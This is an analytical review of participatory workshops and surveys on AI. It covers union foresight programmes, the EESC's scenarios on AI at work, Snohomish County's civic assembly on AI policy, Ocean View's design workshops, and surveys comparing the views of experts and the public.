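Unions have their own reasons to organise workshops, since they have members to consult and, unlike a research team, will still be there in five years. *Using foresight to think and act upon an uncertain future world* (Peels and Ponce del Castillo, 2024), a working paper for the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO), gives the fullest record so far. It covers training and workshops held between 2019 and 2023. The ILO and its training centre ran seven, in Africa, Asia, the Arab states and Europe. Another four were projects by European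 unions whose officials had taken courses at the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI). Peels works for the ILO and Ponce del Castillo for the ETUI, so they are describing their own organisations' programmes.

In most ILO workshops, participants first listed trends, then wrote scenarios, and then used backcasting to plan. Several workshops ended with a list of things the union should stop, start or expand. Organisers used warm-up exercises such as inventing an object from the future and writing an advertisement for it.

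The workshops were usually about how unions could survive and recruit, particularly among young people and informal workers, and rarely about AI. Technology appeared in the scenarios, often as something the union would use. In Southern Africa, participants imagined a domestic workers' union with an app whose chatbot helps members with labour disputes at any hour. Young African trade unionists imagined Kidijitali, a union with no head office that runs its elections on a blockchain (a shared digital record that is hard to alter). Its general secretary is a platform worker with several jobs.

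In the Asia and Pacific workshop, one group imagined that platform workers had won a global agreement with the companies and an ILO convention on their work. Another imagined workers' cooperatives owning some of the world's largest technology companies, with a share in the profits and the decisions. No one in the clone workshops claimed nearly as much of the gains from technology. But the Asia and Pacific participants were union representatives with expertise in subjects such as platform work and digital organising, so their visions may reflect the union movement's ambitions more than what a delivery rider would ask for first.

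Trade unionists don't all agree about technology either. At a 2022 workshop for European food, farming and tourism unions, facilitators asked people to place themselves along a line according to whether they thought technological change would be good or bad for society, and their positions varied widely.

Some groups avoided unpleasant futures. The Ethiopian participants chose not to develop a scenario in which unions become increasingly marginal, and the four scenarios reported from Asia and the Pacific all end well. The Southern African group, by contrast, developed a scenario in which unions nearly disappear because they didn't want to change as the world did. A union that imagines only success gets little practice in deciding what to do when an employer introduces a system over its objections. Outsiders could have raised harder questions, but Peels and Ponce del Castillo report that organisers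 were torn between inviting them and keeping sensitive discussions among trade unionists.

#### What happened afterwards

The best-documented case is ACV Puls, a Belgian union whose members work in areas like healthcare, culture, services and retail. Twenty of its leaders attended an introduction to foresight, and the union put one officer in charge of a project about its future in 2040. In 2022 it spent five months reading studies and interviewing people, including some outside its usual network. It identified 16 trends, used them to write three scenarios, and discussed the scenarios with 120 elected workplace delegates. It also made a short film in which shop stewards look back on 2023 from 2040.

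The union then took its plans to its 2023 congress and set out a roadmap covering four four-year terms. The goals include shorter working time, secure funding for social security, a response to right-wing politics and more participation by members. None of the goals reported in the paper is specifically about AI. Shorter working time could be one way to share the gains from automation, but the union would have to make that connection itself when it bargains.

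Fórsa, an Irish union whose members include public service workers, adopted a strategic plan for 2020 to 2025 and set up a foresight team. Two union officers took ETUI courses. The plan sets responsibilities and deadlines for each objective, which should make progress easier to track. Peels and Ponce del Castillo describe the team and its duties but report no scenarios or demands from members, so the case mainly illustrates how a union prepares to do foresight.

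Two other cases show how much these efforts depend on money and persistence. In the Veneto region of Italy, the CISL union confederation began with 19 young leaders, agreed on ten objectives, carried out its priority actions and monitored progress. The Hungarian federation SZEF had its leaders' political support but was still waiting for funds to hold its first meeting.

Participants told the ILO and ETUI what made foresight work hard to continue at home. Leaders serve short terms and must deal with crises, and colleagues may consider long-term thinking a waste of time. Peels and Ponce del Castillo conclude that a project needs the leadership's support and someone inside the union to keep pushing it. They also call for better evaluation. Their cases show that foresight can produce a plan and occasionally some action, but do not measure whether members were better off.

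More recent union events deal with AI directly. In January 2026 industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, and the ETUI brought together 25 trade unionists for a three-day training event with presentations and discussion but no scenarios or visions. Participants said AI's effects depend on how people design, introduce and regulate it, and they rejected the idea that it automatically replaces workers. The federation's deputy general secretary summed up their message as a demand that unions be fully involved, so that workers share fairly in the gains. Unions in Finland, Italy, Poland and France had already begun to bargain over AI, which gave participants concrete examples to compare.

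### Four European futures and a split vote

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) advises the European Union's institutions, and its members come from employers' organisations, trade unions and other civil society groups. It held two foresight workshops, on 27 June and 26 September 2024, while preparing an opinion on AI at work. The EESC's *Outcome of Foresight workshops* says they followed a method from the European Commission's research centre, but it doesn't name the participants or say how many there were, so it's hard to know whose hopes the results express.

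The June workshop produced four scenarios for 2035, which the Committee published as *The future of AI in the world of work*. Each scenario is a different combination of two uncertainties, geopolitical tension and social acceptance of AI.

| Scenario | Geopolitical tension | Acceptance of AI | Work in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence for all | Low | High | Workers take part from the design of AI systems to their regular audits |
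| AI for us | High | High | Shorter hours for the same income, but more tiring mental work and some monitoring |
| AI for the few | High | Low | No negotiation, fear of spying by employers, and very good conditions for a small group |
| AI in spite of us | Low | Low | Large companies set the terms, and people who refuse to work with AI live on the margins |

Employers and workers negotiate successfully in both futures where people accept AI, and negotiation has collapsed in both where they don't. The scenarios therefore leave out a future that matters a great deal to workers, one where they have a strong say and use it to reject some systems. A union planning with these four futures might conclude that workers will be heard only if they accept AI.

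In the "AI for us" scenario, AI takes over routine tasks, which leaves people with difficult decisions all day and a higher risk of burnout. Regulation and local negotiation then reduce working hours to compensate. Most of the other material treats the end of routine work simply as a benefit.

The September workshop produced a preferred future, *An ideal vision of AI in the world of work* (2024). In it, AI is a "trusted co-worker", and people make the decisions on dismissals and discipline. Workers or their representatives take part from the beginning whenever an employer introduces AI. Regulations prevent the use of AI for surveillance, but the vision then states only that employees should not be "inappropriately monitored", which would allow a lot of monitoring. The vision includes higher productivity and less inequality but does not cover wages or who gets the extra money. It also leaves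 out the shorter hours on the same income that appeared in June.

The Committee's members disagreed sharply about the law, although the vision describes employers and workers as sharing a view of AI's future. The Committee's opinion, *Pro-worker AI*, called for a new EU legal instrument to enforce social dialogue (negotiation and consultation between employers and workers) when organisations deploy AI. It also called for extending protections against algorithmic management from platform workers to all workers.

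The employers' group proposed a counter-opinion, which lost by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions. The group thought the EU could gain AI's benefits for productivity and well-being under existing law, according to the Bulgarian employers' association BIA in *EESC Employers' Group lodges counter-opinion*.

Agreeing that workers should be involved in 2035 is much easier than agreeing on who must consult them next year. The opinion repeats the workshops' emphasis on social dialogue, but the Committee's trade unionists would probably have asked for that anyway, and none of these documents shows what the workshops changed.

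### Which demands recur

Some patterns are visible in the studies, but counting how often each demand appears would be falsely precise because the studies used different methods with different people.

| Demand | Where it appears | Disagreement or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement on dismissal and discipline | Hu and colleagues; EESC vision | Whether a person makes the decision or only reviews it |
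| A say before AI arrives | industriAll Europe; EESC opinion | Employers on the Committee opposed new law |
| Limits on data and monitoring | Hu and colleagues; EESC vision | How much monitoring is acceptable, and how much staff may know |
| Protection from blame, and a way to appeal | Hu and colleagues; home care focus groups | Managers fear blame too |
| A share of the gains | Union workshops; one EESC scenario | Hardly arises in the studies of office work |
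| Control over pace and method | Salovaara and Vahvelainen, as a preference | Some participants liked a points system |
| A right to refuse | Hu and colleagues | Participants doubted that most workers could use it |

Human judgement on dismissals has the best support, because it came up in two exercises with no obvious connection. People may partly be repeating a familiar principle, since EU data protection law already restricts important decisions made by software alone. The worker in the clone workshops wanted a person to review such decisions, while the EESC's vision has a person make them. The difference matters because a manager who approves 40 recommended dismissals in one afternoon, without considering each case, has still reviewed them on paper.

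Requests for consultation and a share of the gains recur mainly in union material. The unions know each other, attend the same courses and have members on the Committee, so these are not independent findings. In the clone workshops, people talked about the time AI would save, but nobody Hu and colleagues quote asks for higher pay or shorter hours in return. Individual employees may think first about their manager and their next promotion, while unions may think first about the whole workforce, which would be a good reason to hold both kinds of workshop.

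Workshop participants say surprisingly little about the pace of work, even though algorithmic management often sets it. Office workers may not mention pace because they largely set their own. Warehouse workers might well put it near the top of their list, but we can't tell from these studies.

A few ideas appear only once or twice, too rarely to count as general demands, but could be worth testing elsewhere. They include using a manager's AI clone to keep a record of contradictory instructions, giving union members a chatbot for disputes, and hiding the AI's opinion until the worker has formed their own.

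*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Shao and colleagues that asked 1,500 workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. It compared what workers wanted with what AI could do. AI could already do some of the tasks that workers wanted to hand over, but couldn't yet do others well. Workers wanted to keep a "red light" group of tasks even when AI could do them.

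The survey covers far more jobs than any workshop, and it supports the impression that people welcome some automation and reject some. But a list of tasks doesn't show who should hear an appeal or what an employer should do with location data, the questions on which workshop participants had most to add. Lund and colleagues argue that forecasts that ignore workers' wishes will overestimate job losses wherever workers keep control over how they do their work. The manager and worker who expected refusers to lose their jobs evidently didn't think workers had that control in their workplace.

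## What do residents ask for when AI comes to their area?

What residents ask for depends a good deal on whether AI is already in use in their area. In Snohomish County, Washington, the local government was using several AI tools before it asked residents about any of them. Residents wanted to know when they were dealing with AI, to have people make the final decisions and to be able to appeal. In Ocean View, a low-income township in Cape Town, many people can't afford the internet connection that most AI needs. Residents there imagined AI that would speak their dialect, work offline and help them write a job application.

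The accounts of Snohomish County's civic assembly come from local reporters, the organisers and people who worked with them. The Cape Town workshops were a research project, which the researchers wrote up with two leaders of the community organisation that recruited the participants.

### How Snohomish County came to hold an assembly

Civic Genius, part of the non-profit National Civic League, wanted more American local governments to try civic assemblies and was looking for a place to hold one. *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), an Everett Herald editorial urging residents to apply, reports that a university centre recommended two county council members. Nate Nehring, a Republican, and Jared Mead, a Democrat, had worked together on political divisions since 2021. They suggested AI as the subject, which Nehring thought was pressing but perhaps less polarising than others.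 The council approved the assembly three to one in July 2025.

KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* is the fullest account of what followed. Earlier, KNKX, a public radio station, and the television station Cascade PBS had shown through public records that city employees in the area were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. In *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, Sanford (2026) writes that Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, credits this reporting with starting the assembly.

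Her account doesn't quite fit the dates in the Everett Herald, which puts the council's vote in July and the reports in late August. Unless one date is wrong, the reports strengthened a plan that already existed. Residents had another reason to worry in January 2026, when KNKX reported that an employee of the city of Bellingham had prompted an AI tool to steer its answers about a software contract away from one supplier and towards another. The winning bid cost $1 million more than the losing one.

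### Forty members or twenty-nine?

In Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, Youngblood describes how Civic Genius recruited participants. It posted 15,000 letters, using the voter file and tax records, and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address. A computer program then drew a sample from those who replied, balancing it by characteristics such as age, gender, race and location. The sample therefore included only people who were already willing to spend three weekends on AI.

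Members received $500 each, and the organisers provided childcare. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like* puts the work at roughly 40 hours, which makes the pay about $12.50 an hour. Five foundations supported the project.

Reports differ on how many people took part. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* describes 40 residents starting work on the weekend of 2 May, while KNKX and Sanford give 29. Barrett and Greene's account may explain the difference. They report that Civic Genius selected 40 people, 32 came on "the first day", and 29 helped form the final recommendations.

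It isn't clear which first day they mean. Youngblood remembers "five tables of eight" at the second weekend, which would be 40 people, so the 32 may be the turnout at the start of the final weekend. Either way, 40 people were selected and 29 finished, a loss of more than a quarter, and the votes should be measured against 29. Even if the original 40 matched the county, the remaining 29 may not have, and the reports don't describe the 11 who left.

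### Three weekends in Everett

The members included a retired engineer, a social worker, a teacher and a police officer in training. Some wanted the county to use no AI. Jessica Rhodes, who works with children at an elementary school, said she was "very against AI", partly because of its effect on the environment. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who used AI every day, hoped to help the county become more efficient.

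Assembly members heard from AI specialists, law professors, a city councillor who also works for Dell, and a visiting former prime minister of Norway. The KNKX reporter also took questions about the ChatGPT stories. Nobody from the county spoke, although Nehring had recommended sending its IT staff. A county spokesperson told KNKX that the county executive kept employees away to protect the assembly's independence. Several members questioned hearing from technology companies but not from the employees who would have to follow the new rules.

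Al Hleileh, one of the speakers, runs a company called Civic Marketplace. He told Barrett and Greene that members asked what happens to their data when someone buys the supplier, and whether they would ever know that an algorithm had influenced a decision about a permit or a benefit. He said these questions were unlike those he usually hears in government technology circles. His company also supported the article, which is a reason to discount his praise for the process somewhat. But the questions are specific, and the assembly later passed recommendations on several of the same points.

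Small groups then looked through a list of the AI tools the county already had, including Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read number plates, and Cora, which helps emergency operators decide what to ask a caller. One member asked why they were there if the county was already using it all. Another, Hillary Moralez, complained that the county had made many decisions without residents' input. The consultation had come late, but the assembly could still write rules for how the county used the tools.

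#### Acting out an emergency call

On the second weekend, members acted out imagined scenes in an exercise the organisers called civic theatre. In one, a caller reported a heart attack to an AI phone operator that didn't seem to recognise how serious it was. In another, a resident confronted an elected official about new data centres at a tense public meeting. Milka Pantelic, who led the exercise, wanted people to understand other points of view and see the value of their own.

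People, not AI, answer emergency calls in Snohomish County, so the first scene went well beyond anything the county was doing. Some members had already worried at the first weekend that AI would replace the operators. The scene may have strengthened that fear, but without a second group that skipped the theatre, nobody can tell by how much. AI caused the trouble in both scenes that KNKX describes. A fairer set might have included AI translation helping a caller who speaks no English get through at once, a use Moralez came to appreciate by the end.

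Members then wrote proposals and posted them on the walls for others to comment on with sticky notes. One group wanted the county to stop using any system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, while others preferred a limit of 5%. Members also argued over whether employees should disclose when they use AI to answer emails or not use it for emails at all. They argued much less about automated phone calls, which Moralez said "pretty much everybody hates".

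Different groups came up with similar ideas, which Youngblood took as a sign that the ideas would appeal widely. But the groups had heard the same speakers, acted in the same scenes and read each other's notes on the walls, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of wide appeal than agreement between separate assemblies would be.

### What passed, and what missed by a vote

On the final weekend, 6 and 7 June, members edited the proposals on monitors at their tables. They then voted anonymously by phone while a large screen showed the running total. People who voted late could see the count so far, which may have pushed some results closer to unanimity.

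A proposal needed 80% of the vote to pass. With 29 people voting, that meant 24 votes, so any six members could block a proposal. Of more than 50 proposals, 35 passed. The final report also listed those that got more than half the votes but less than 80%, as having "broad support".

| Recommendation | Support |
|---|---|
| Use AI only if it is the best solution to the problem | 100% |
| Tell residents immediately and plainly when they are communicating with an AI system | Over 95% |
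| If an algorithm's result harms a resident, have an employee check it and offer an appeal | Over 95% |
| Audit AI systems, at intervals that depend on their risk | Over 95% |
| Consider current and future costs and how they affect residents | Over 95% |
| Have people make all final decisions | At least 80% |
| Disclose the use of AI in replies to residents' emails | At least 80% |
| Give residents legal recourse if their data leaks | At least 80% |
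| Set up a human oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees | At least 80% |
| Use AI to help employees and not to replace a whole department or type of job | 79% (did not pass) |

If everyone voted, support above 95% means that at most one person did not support a given recommendation. Some of the recommendations would be hard to oppose, such as taking the county's budget into account. Others would change employees' work, for example by requiring them to check by hand every result that harms a resident. The oversight board may matter most, because its job would include classifying systems by risk and working out how to audit them, which the assembly had no time to do.

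The proposal on jobs got 79%. If all 29 members voted, that is 23 votes, one short of the number it needed. Rhodes, who had arrived strongly opposed to AI, told KNKX that there had been a lot of debate, and that it wasn't feasible to keep every employee while paying for an AI system that did their work. Residents pay for the county's staff through their taxes, so they are partly in the position of an employer, and their interests differ from those of the workers in the clone workshops. Still, nearly four in five members supported the proposal, so the vote should not be described as a rejection of job protection. Another draw of the lottery could easily have produced the extra vote.

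Some members changed their minds. Raithatha said he had begun to consider social and equity questions that hadn't occurred to him. Moralez had hoped to "basically just stop everything" and came to understand that this was "completely not an option". Her remark doesn't make clear whether other members persuaded her or she concluded that the assembly's question had ruled it out. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, published before the event, describes the task as considering how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient", which presupposes that the county will use it.

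### The argument over data centres

Rhodes thought the assembly's scope was too narrow. She said facilitators had been "very dismissive about our environmental concerns" and steered people back to the assigned topic whenever they came up. Youngblood replied that an assembly has a specific question to answer, and that this one was supposed to guide the council on it. She also told KNKX that facilitators had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county controls directly.

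The remit is a reasonable defence, because twenty-nine people can't settle every question about AI in 40 hours and the council had asked about its own use of the technology. The point about control is weaker, since the council evidently had the power to pause data-centre development and did so later in June. Members also had good reason to expect a discussion of data centres, because the organisers had advertised a "360-degree view" that included environmental considerations and had then staged a scene about them.

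Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time. After some back-and-forth, the facilitators agreed to put them in a separate appendix to the final report. That was better than leaving them out, because the council can see that some members wanted to say more. But KNKX doesn't mention a vote on the appendix, and without one the council can't tell how many members agreed with it.

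Assembly members could choose their own words but had less freedom to choose the subject, although Youngblood had told the Everett Herald beforehand that they would "start with a blank page". Afterwards, she told Barrett and Greene that the recommendations were practical because they did not include things like banning all data centres.

Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*, reported on 25 June that the moratorium would last at least six months while the council wrote permanent policies. The council acted after the assembly's last weekend but before formally receiving the assembly's report. Data centres had come up often in the assembly, but no published account links its work to the moratorium.

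### What the council has done since

A group of members was due to present the report to the council on 8 July. *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, which the German campaign group Mehr Demokratie wrote with the help of AI, confirms that the presentation took place. Richmond (2026) reported on the council's response on 13 July in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*.

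Recognition doesn't commit the council to anything. In January the Everett Herald reported that the council was expected to say which proposals it would and wouldn't adopt, and why. No response seems to have reached the news by early November, though county records may contain one. Local laws take time and public hearings to pass, so a few months of silence doesn't mean the council has refused.

Mead told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt every recommendation but that he would be disappointed if it just filed them away. He also admitted that most elected officials, himself included, had little idea how government was using AI. He and Nehring were both listed as speakers for *Assembling in the Age of AI*, New America's 2 November online event about the assembly.

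An evaluation should eventually provide more evidence of how well the process worked. The evaluator, FIDE North America, advised on the assembly's design, although the Everett Herald called the evaluation independent.

### Ocean View's dialect and its data costs

Ocean View dates from 1968, when South Africa's apartheid government forced people out of surrounding areas and resettled them there. The township has long suffered from poverty, crime and poor access to schools and healthcare. *Collectively Reimagining Artificial Intelligence With Marginalized Communities* (Oluwatuyi, Pillay and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops there, each six to seven hours long, the last in February 2025. The local partner was Art Vibrations Inc. II, a youth organisation that has worked through the performing arts since 1988. Its leaders recruited the participants, helped plan the workshops and ran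 some sessions.

Twenty-four people aged 17 to 60 came to the first workshop. They included teachers, entrepreneurs, musicians, dancers and people who grew food at home. Eighteen came to the second and 12 to the third, mainly because the others had caring responsibilities or irregular working hours. The researchers didn't replace them, since newcomers would have missed the earlier training. Participants received phone credit worth about $12 to try AI tools, and about $18 for taking part.

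Before the first workshop, the researchers asked local artists what AI meant to them, without explaining how it works. At the workshop, a dancer performed a solo with robot-like movements, a singer presented an AI-generated rap, and a painter showed an abstract picture. The group then tried chatbots, a video generator and a farming assistant. They also looked at an AI-managed system for growing plants without soil, which an earlier project had installed in the township.

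#### What participants thought of AI

Older participants feared losing their place in the community. One woman said that young people normally learn from their elders' mistakes, and that if AI became smarter, "we will become valueless". An older man insisted that the community "doesn't consist only of youngsters" and that his generation must have input. Younger people tended to treat AI as an extension of the tools they already used.

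The artists disagreed about their prospects. Dancers felt fairly safe because new moves appear every day and depend on a human body. Musicians were more worried, since AI can already imitate a voice. Dancers also liked the audience they could reach through TikTok. Participants counted TikTok as AI, so their comments about AI don't all concern the same technology.

Nearly everything participants raised was about money. One asked whether to put 50 rand "towards the robot" or towards bread. Another said that people in Ocean View didn't have a computer or even a working kettle. Many AI services are free to anyone with a smartphone and a steady connection, but Oluwatuyi and colleagues point out that these are the expensive part for many residents.

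#### What they designed

In the second workshop, three groups each answered a "what if" question about a subject of their choice. One designed a home security system with a fingerprint scanner at the door that warns the household when someone tries to get in. A woman in this group described hearing someone at her door at two in the morning and not knowing whether it was safe to open. Another group drew a system that would clean dishwater and use it to water crops.

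The education group designed StreetWise, an app that would help with schoolwork, job applications and practical life skills. Users would speak to it in Afrikaaps, a language or dialect related to Afrikaans that most participants spoke at home. It would work offline and print a plan for the user to take away. Ocean View has one high school, and participants said many pupils drop out to earn money for their families.

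In the third workshop, two groups designed AI for the whole township. AlvinBot was a house where residents could get free information, lessons and help with a CV, all offline. Dinges (an Afrikaaps word for almost any thing or person) was a translator that would understand local culture as well as words. It would help people deal with government offices, find schools and community events, and get directions in informal settlements, which ordinary navigation apps often fail to recognise.

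An outside developer might have thought of translation or CV writing, but the printout and the offline house are less obvious. Both ideas come from knowing what it's like to look for work with no computer and an expensive internet connection.

#### How much came from the workshop itself

Language mattered to participants for practical reasons and as part of their identity. One member of the education group said an app would be "pointless" if it didn't include their dialect. But the demonstrations that opened the second and third workshops may have made language more prominent. In the second, the artists presented a voice assistant that spoke Afrikaaps, and the education group then gave its own app an Afrikaaps voice. In the third, the artists presented an Afrikaaps chatbot named Jongetjie, or "young man", and Dinges built on it by adding a female voice. The artists were residents and participants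 themselves, so this influence came from inside the community, but it still makes it harder to know how many people would have put language first without the demonstrations.

Oluwatuyi and colleagues framed their questions around AI as the solution. In the third workshop, participants had to think of problems in Ocean View and imagine an AI system to help solve them. An online course might help a teenager who leaves school because his family needs his wages, but the family would still need the money. Nobody asked whether a second high school, a bursary or cheaper mobile data would do more good. The researchers acknowledge that they kept the focus on AI, and they recommend more open questions in future.

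The researchers also argue that participants set limits on AI to protect their skills and livelihoods. The first workshop's discussion partly supports this, since musicians feared for their work and others called AI uncreative. The designs support it less well. As the researchers describe them, none forbids AI from doing anything, and one of the artists' own exhibits was a robot that teaches dance.

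The paper also gives little idea of what the groups argued about. From the second workshop, the researchers kept the ideas and quotations that led to each group's chosen design, and from the third they report only the designs and the services those designs would provide. Any objection to a fingerprint scanner, for example, would be missing from the record.

The researchers plan to build chatbots based on some of the designs, including a language model for Afrikaaps. They think this is technically possible, but they would first have to collect enough Afrikaaps text or speech ethically. The participants all had links to two local organisations, and only half saw the final designs being made. Before collecting anyone's speech, it would be sensible to ask more of the township's estimated 40,000 people whether they want this and who should own the result.

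### Other local meetings

*Society 2035* (2026), from ZeMKI, a media research centre at the University of Bremen, announced a future workshop at the Neue Vahr community centre in Bremen, Germany, on 28 October 2026. Residents were to spend six hours using scenarios to discuss how people will find out about their city and take part in its life in 2035, and what role platforms, journalism and AI will play. The researchers had already interviewed pioneers in the field about their visions and wanted to add the views of citizens. The announcement came out on the day of the workshop, so it contains no results.

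In Seattle, just south of Snohomish County, the Democratic Socialists of America and two other groups organised their own series of People's Forums on AI over the autumn and winter before the state's 2026 legislative session, Common Dreams reports. A network grew out of the forums and campaigned for state laws on AI and data centres. Most of the bills it supported failed, after industry lobbyists had watered them down. The forums may have been ordinary political meetings and not futures workshops, and people who come to an activist meeting about AI are not a representative sample of the city. But unlike the Snohomish assembly, whose members only exchanged telephone numbers at the end, the forums left behind an organisation that can keep pressing for what participants wanted.

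A county-wide lottery is also a poor way to hear from small communities. Snohomish County has about 870,000 people, three federally recognised Native American tribes, and rural towns such as Darrington, population 1,500. If the county filled 29 seats strictly at random, somebody from Darrington would get one about once in every 20 assemblies. A neighbourhood that the police watch closely has the same problem. The county's tools include number-plate cameras, which probably matter more to people the police often stop. Yet the recommendations described in the press are general rules and don't single out the cameras. To learn what a tribe, a small town or a heavily policed neighbourhood wants from AI, a county would have to hold a workshop there.

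### What recurs and what is local

| Demand | Snohomish County | Ocean View |
|---|---|---|
| A say in how AI develops | An oversight board that includes residents | Older people insisted on having an input |
| Disclosure | Passed, for AI communication systems and for emails | Not reported |
| Human decisions | Passed | Fear that AI would replace elders' guidance, but no rule |
| Recourse | Passed, for harmful results and leaked data | Not reported |
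| Protection of livelihoods | 79% for a limit on replacing staff | Musicians worried about imitation |
| Fit with local needs | AI only where it is the best solution | Dialect, offline use, low cost and local directions |
| Refusal | The county must justify each use | The question assumed that there would be AI |

A list of general principles would overstate what the two places have in common. People in both wanted a say, and some in both worried about jobs. But only people in Snohomish County asked for disclosure, human decisions and recourse, which closely resemble what office workers asked for in the clone workshops. Home care workers, who hadn't known that their agencies already used AI, had a similar reason to want disclosure. These demands seem to arise when an institution is already using AI on people who can't easily leave. People dealing with other such institutions would probably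 ask for the same things, although American residents and office workers may also have picked up these ideas from the news.

Ocean View's demands are more specific to the place. An Afrikaaps voice, for example, would be useless in Everett. But the general idea that a system should work in the language people speak and on the devices they already have might well matter in Everett too, where public school pupils speak more than 50 languages.

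Residents of Snohomish and Ocean View may have asked for different things because the organisers gave them different tasks, so the results don't show that poorer communities care about access and richer ones about rights. Civic Genius had Snohomish residents write rules for a government, while the researchers in Ocean View had residents invent something useful. Ocean View residents might also have demanded an appeal if they had been writing rules for software that decides who gets a government grant, and somebody in Snohomish might have suggested a translator if the task had been to design an AI service. Holding both exercises in each place would show how much of the difference comes from the task.

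The right to refuse is the least developed demand in either place. Snohomish members agreed unanimously that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution, which allows the county to say no. Individual residents would know when they are talking to an AI system and could appeal if its decision harms them, but none of the recommendations reported in the press lets them insist on speaking to a person from the start. This is surprising, because people in the room kept saying that they never wanted to talk to a robot.

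## Do workshops find preferences that expert processes miss?

Workshops probably do find preferences that expert processes miss, but no direct test has yet shown this for AI. Surveys give fairly good evidence that the public is more concerned than experts about some well-known harms, such as job losses. There is much less evidence that ordinary people think of harms that experts have never considered.

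A workshop could add any of four things to an expert process:

- a new harm, which the experts did not have on their list at all
- a different weight on a known harm, when both groups expect job losses but one group minds them more
- local facts, such as a valley on the care workers' route with no phone signal
- an objection to the purpose of a system, when someone thinks software shouldn't choose who visits a dying client, however well it chooses

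Weights and objections are preferences. New harms and local facts are claims about the world, so somebody can check them.

### What a direct test would look like

To find out whether its workshop had been worth holding, the council in the care-visit example could ask care workers and clients what worried them about the scheduling software. It would ask an equal number of specialists the same question, with the same briefing and the same amount of time. Someone would then shuffle the answers and remove anything that revealed who wrote them, so that the coders, who sort answers into themes, wouldn't know which group each answer came from. Coders who knew the source and hoped to find new ideas among care workers would tend to find them.

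The council would then list the themes that only one group had raised. A long list proves little, since a group can produce one by worrying about everything, so two years later the council would check which worries had come true and done real damage. For preferences, it would check whether other care workers and clients shared them, and whether knowing about them would have changed the contract.

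The result would also depend on the specialists. Many real expert processes consist of one consultant with a template, and a workshop could outperform that consultant without outperforming a good panel of specialists.

Most workshop studies can't pass this test because they have no expert group. The Ocean View researchers, for example, didn't ask outside developers to design something for the township, so nobody knows whether a developer would have thought of the printout. Studies that do involve experts often mix the two groups, and a scenario that a nurse and an engineer write together doesn't show what either would have written alone. According to *Scenarios in Computing Research*, non-experts alone wrote the scenarios in 20% of the works it reviewed, experts and non-experts both wrote them in another 27%, and experts wrote them and non-experts evaluated them in a further 17%.

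The closest comparison comes from outside AI. *Bridging epistemologies* (2019) compared the content of citizen-based and expert-based foresight studies about European research policy and found significant divisions between them. But the foresight studies used a variety of methods, which could explain some of the difference.

### The same harms, weighed differently

The most detailed comparison for AI is a survey by Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 things AI might do within ten years, from creating many jobs to becoming omniscient. Each person rated 15 of these, chosen at random, on how likely they were, how risky they were for that person, how useful they would be, and whether it would be good or bad if they happened.

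The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, so one step on the original six-point scale equals 40 points. Experts rated likelihood at 25 on average, compared with 13 for the public. The experts also saw less risk (19 against 35) and more benefit (15 against −5), and their overall judgement was less negative (−4 against −20). All four differences are statistically significant, but the largest is only about half a step on the original scale.

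The two groups also ranked the 71 statements similarly. The correlation between their ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.73 for likelihood and 0.86 for overall value. But they disagreed more on some statements, such as these six.

| Within ten years, AI… | Likelihood (experts / public) | Personal risk (experts / public) | Good or bad (experts / public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 3 / −34 |
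| drives cars independently | 60 / 69 | −11 / 36 | 50 / 4 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 / 26 | 18 / 40 | −48 / −44 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −51 / −46 |
| knows everything about me | 35 / 44 | 74 / 61 | −63 / −47 |
| divides society | 44 / 42 | 58 / 47 | −78 / −40 |

The first row is the clearest example of the two groups weighing the same outcome differently. Both thought AI would probably destroy many jobs, and they saw about the same risk to themselves. But when they assumed it had happened, the experts were close to neutral and the public thought it was bad. Both groups would dislike loneliness about equally, but only the public expects it. That is a disagreement about what will happen, and a workshop can't settle it by asking people what they want.

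Experts were sometimes more worried than the public. They saw more risk in an AI that knows everything about them, and they viewed a divided society more negatively. Each expert rated only 15 statements, so only about 25 experts rated any one statement, and the figures for individual statements are rough.

Brauner and colleagues also estimated that benefit counted about three times as much as risk in the experts' overall judgement of AI, and about twice as much in the public's. They suggest that familiarity with AI may make experts less worried, or that negative media coverage may make the public more worried, but they didn't ask anyone for reasons.

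Age and gender may explain part of the gap, since the comparison doesn't adjust for either. The experts' median age was about 37 and more than three-quarters were men, while the public's median age was 51 and just over half were women. An American survey suggests that gender, at least, matters a lot. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center study, found that 63% of male AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of female experts.

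In 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults, weighted to represent the population, and 1,013 experts who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. The results show the same mixture of differences and agreement.

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
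| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |
| Think AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |

Control is among the things workers and residents ask for most, and most of these experts also wanted more of it, so an expert panel would probably have listed it without a workshop. The bottom row may help explain the difference over jobs, since people who expect to gain from a change can more easily accept its costs.

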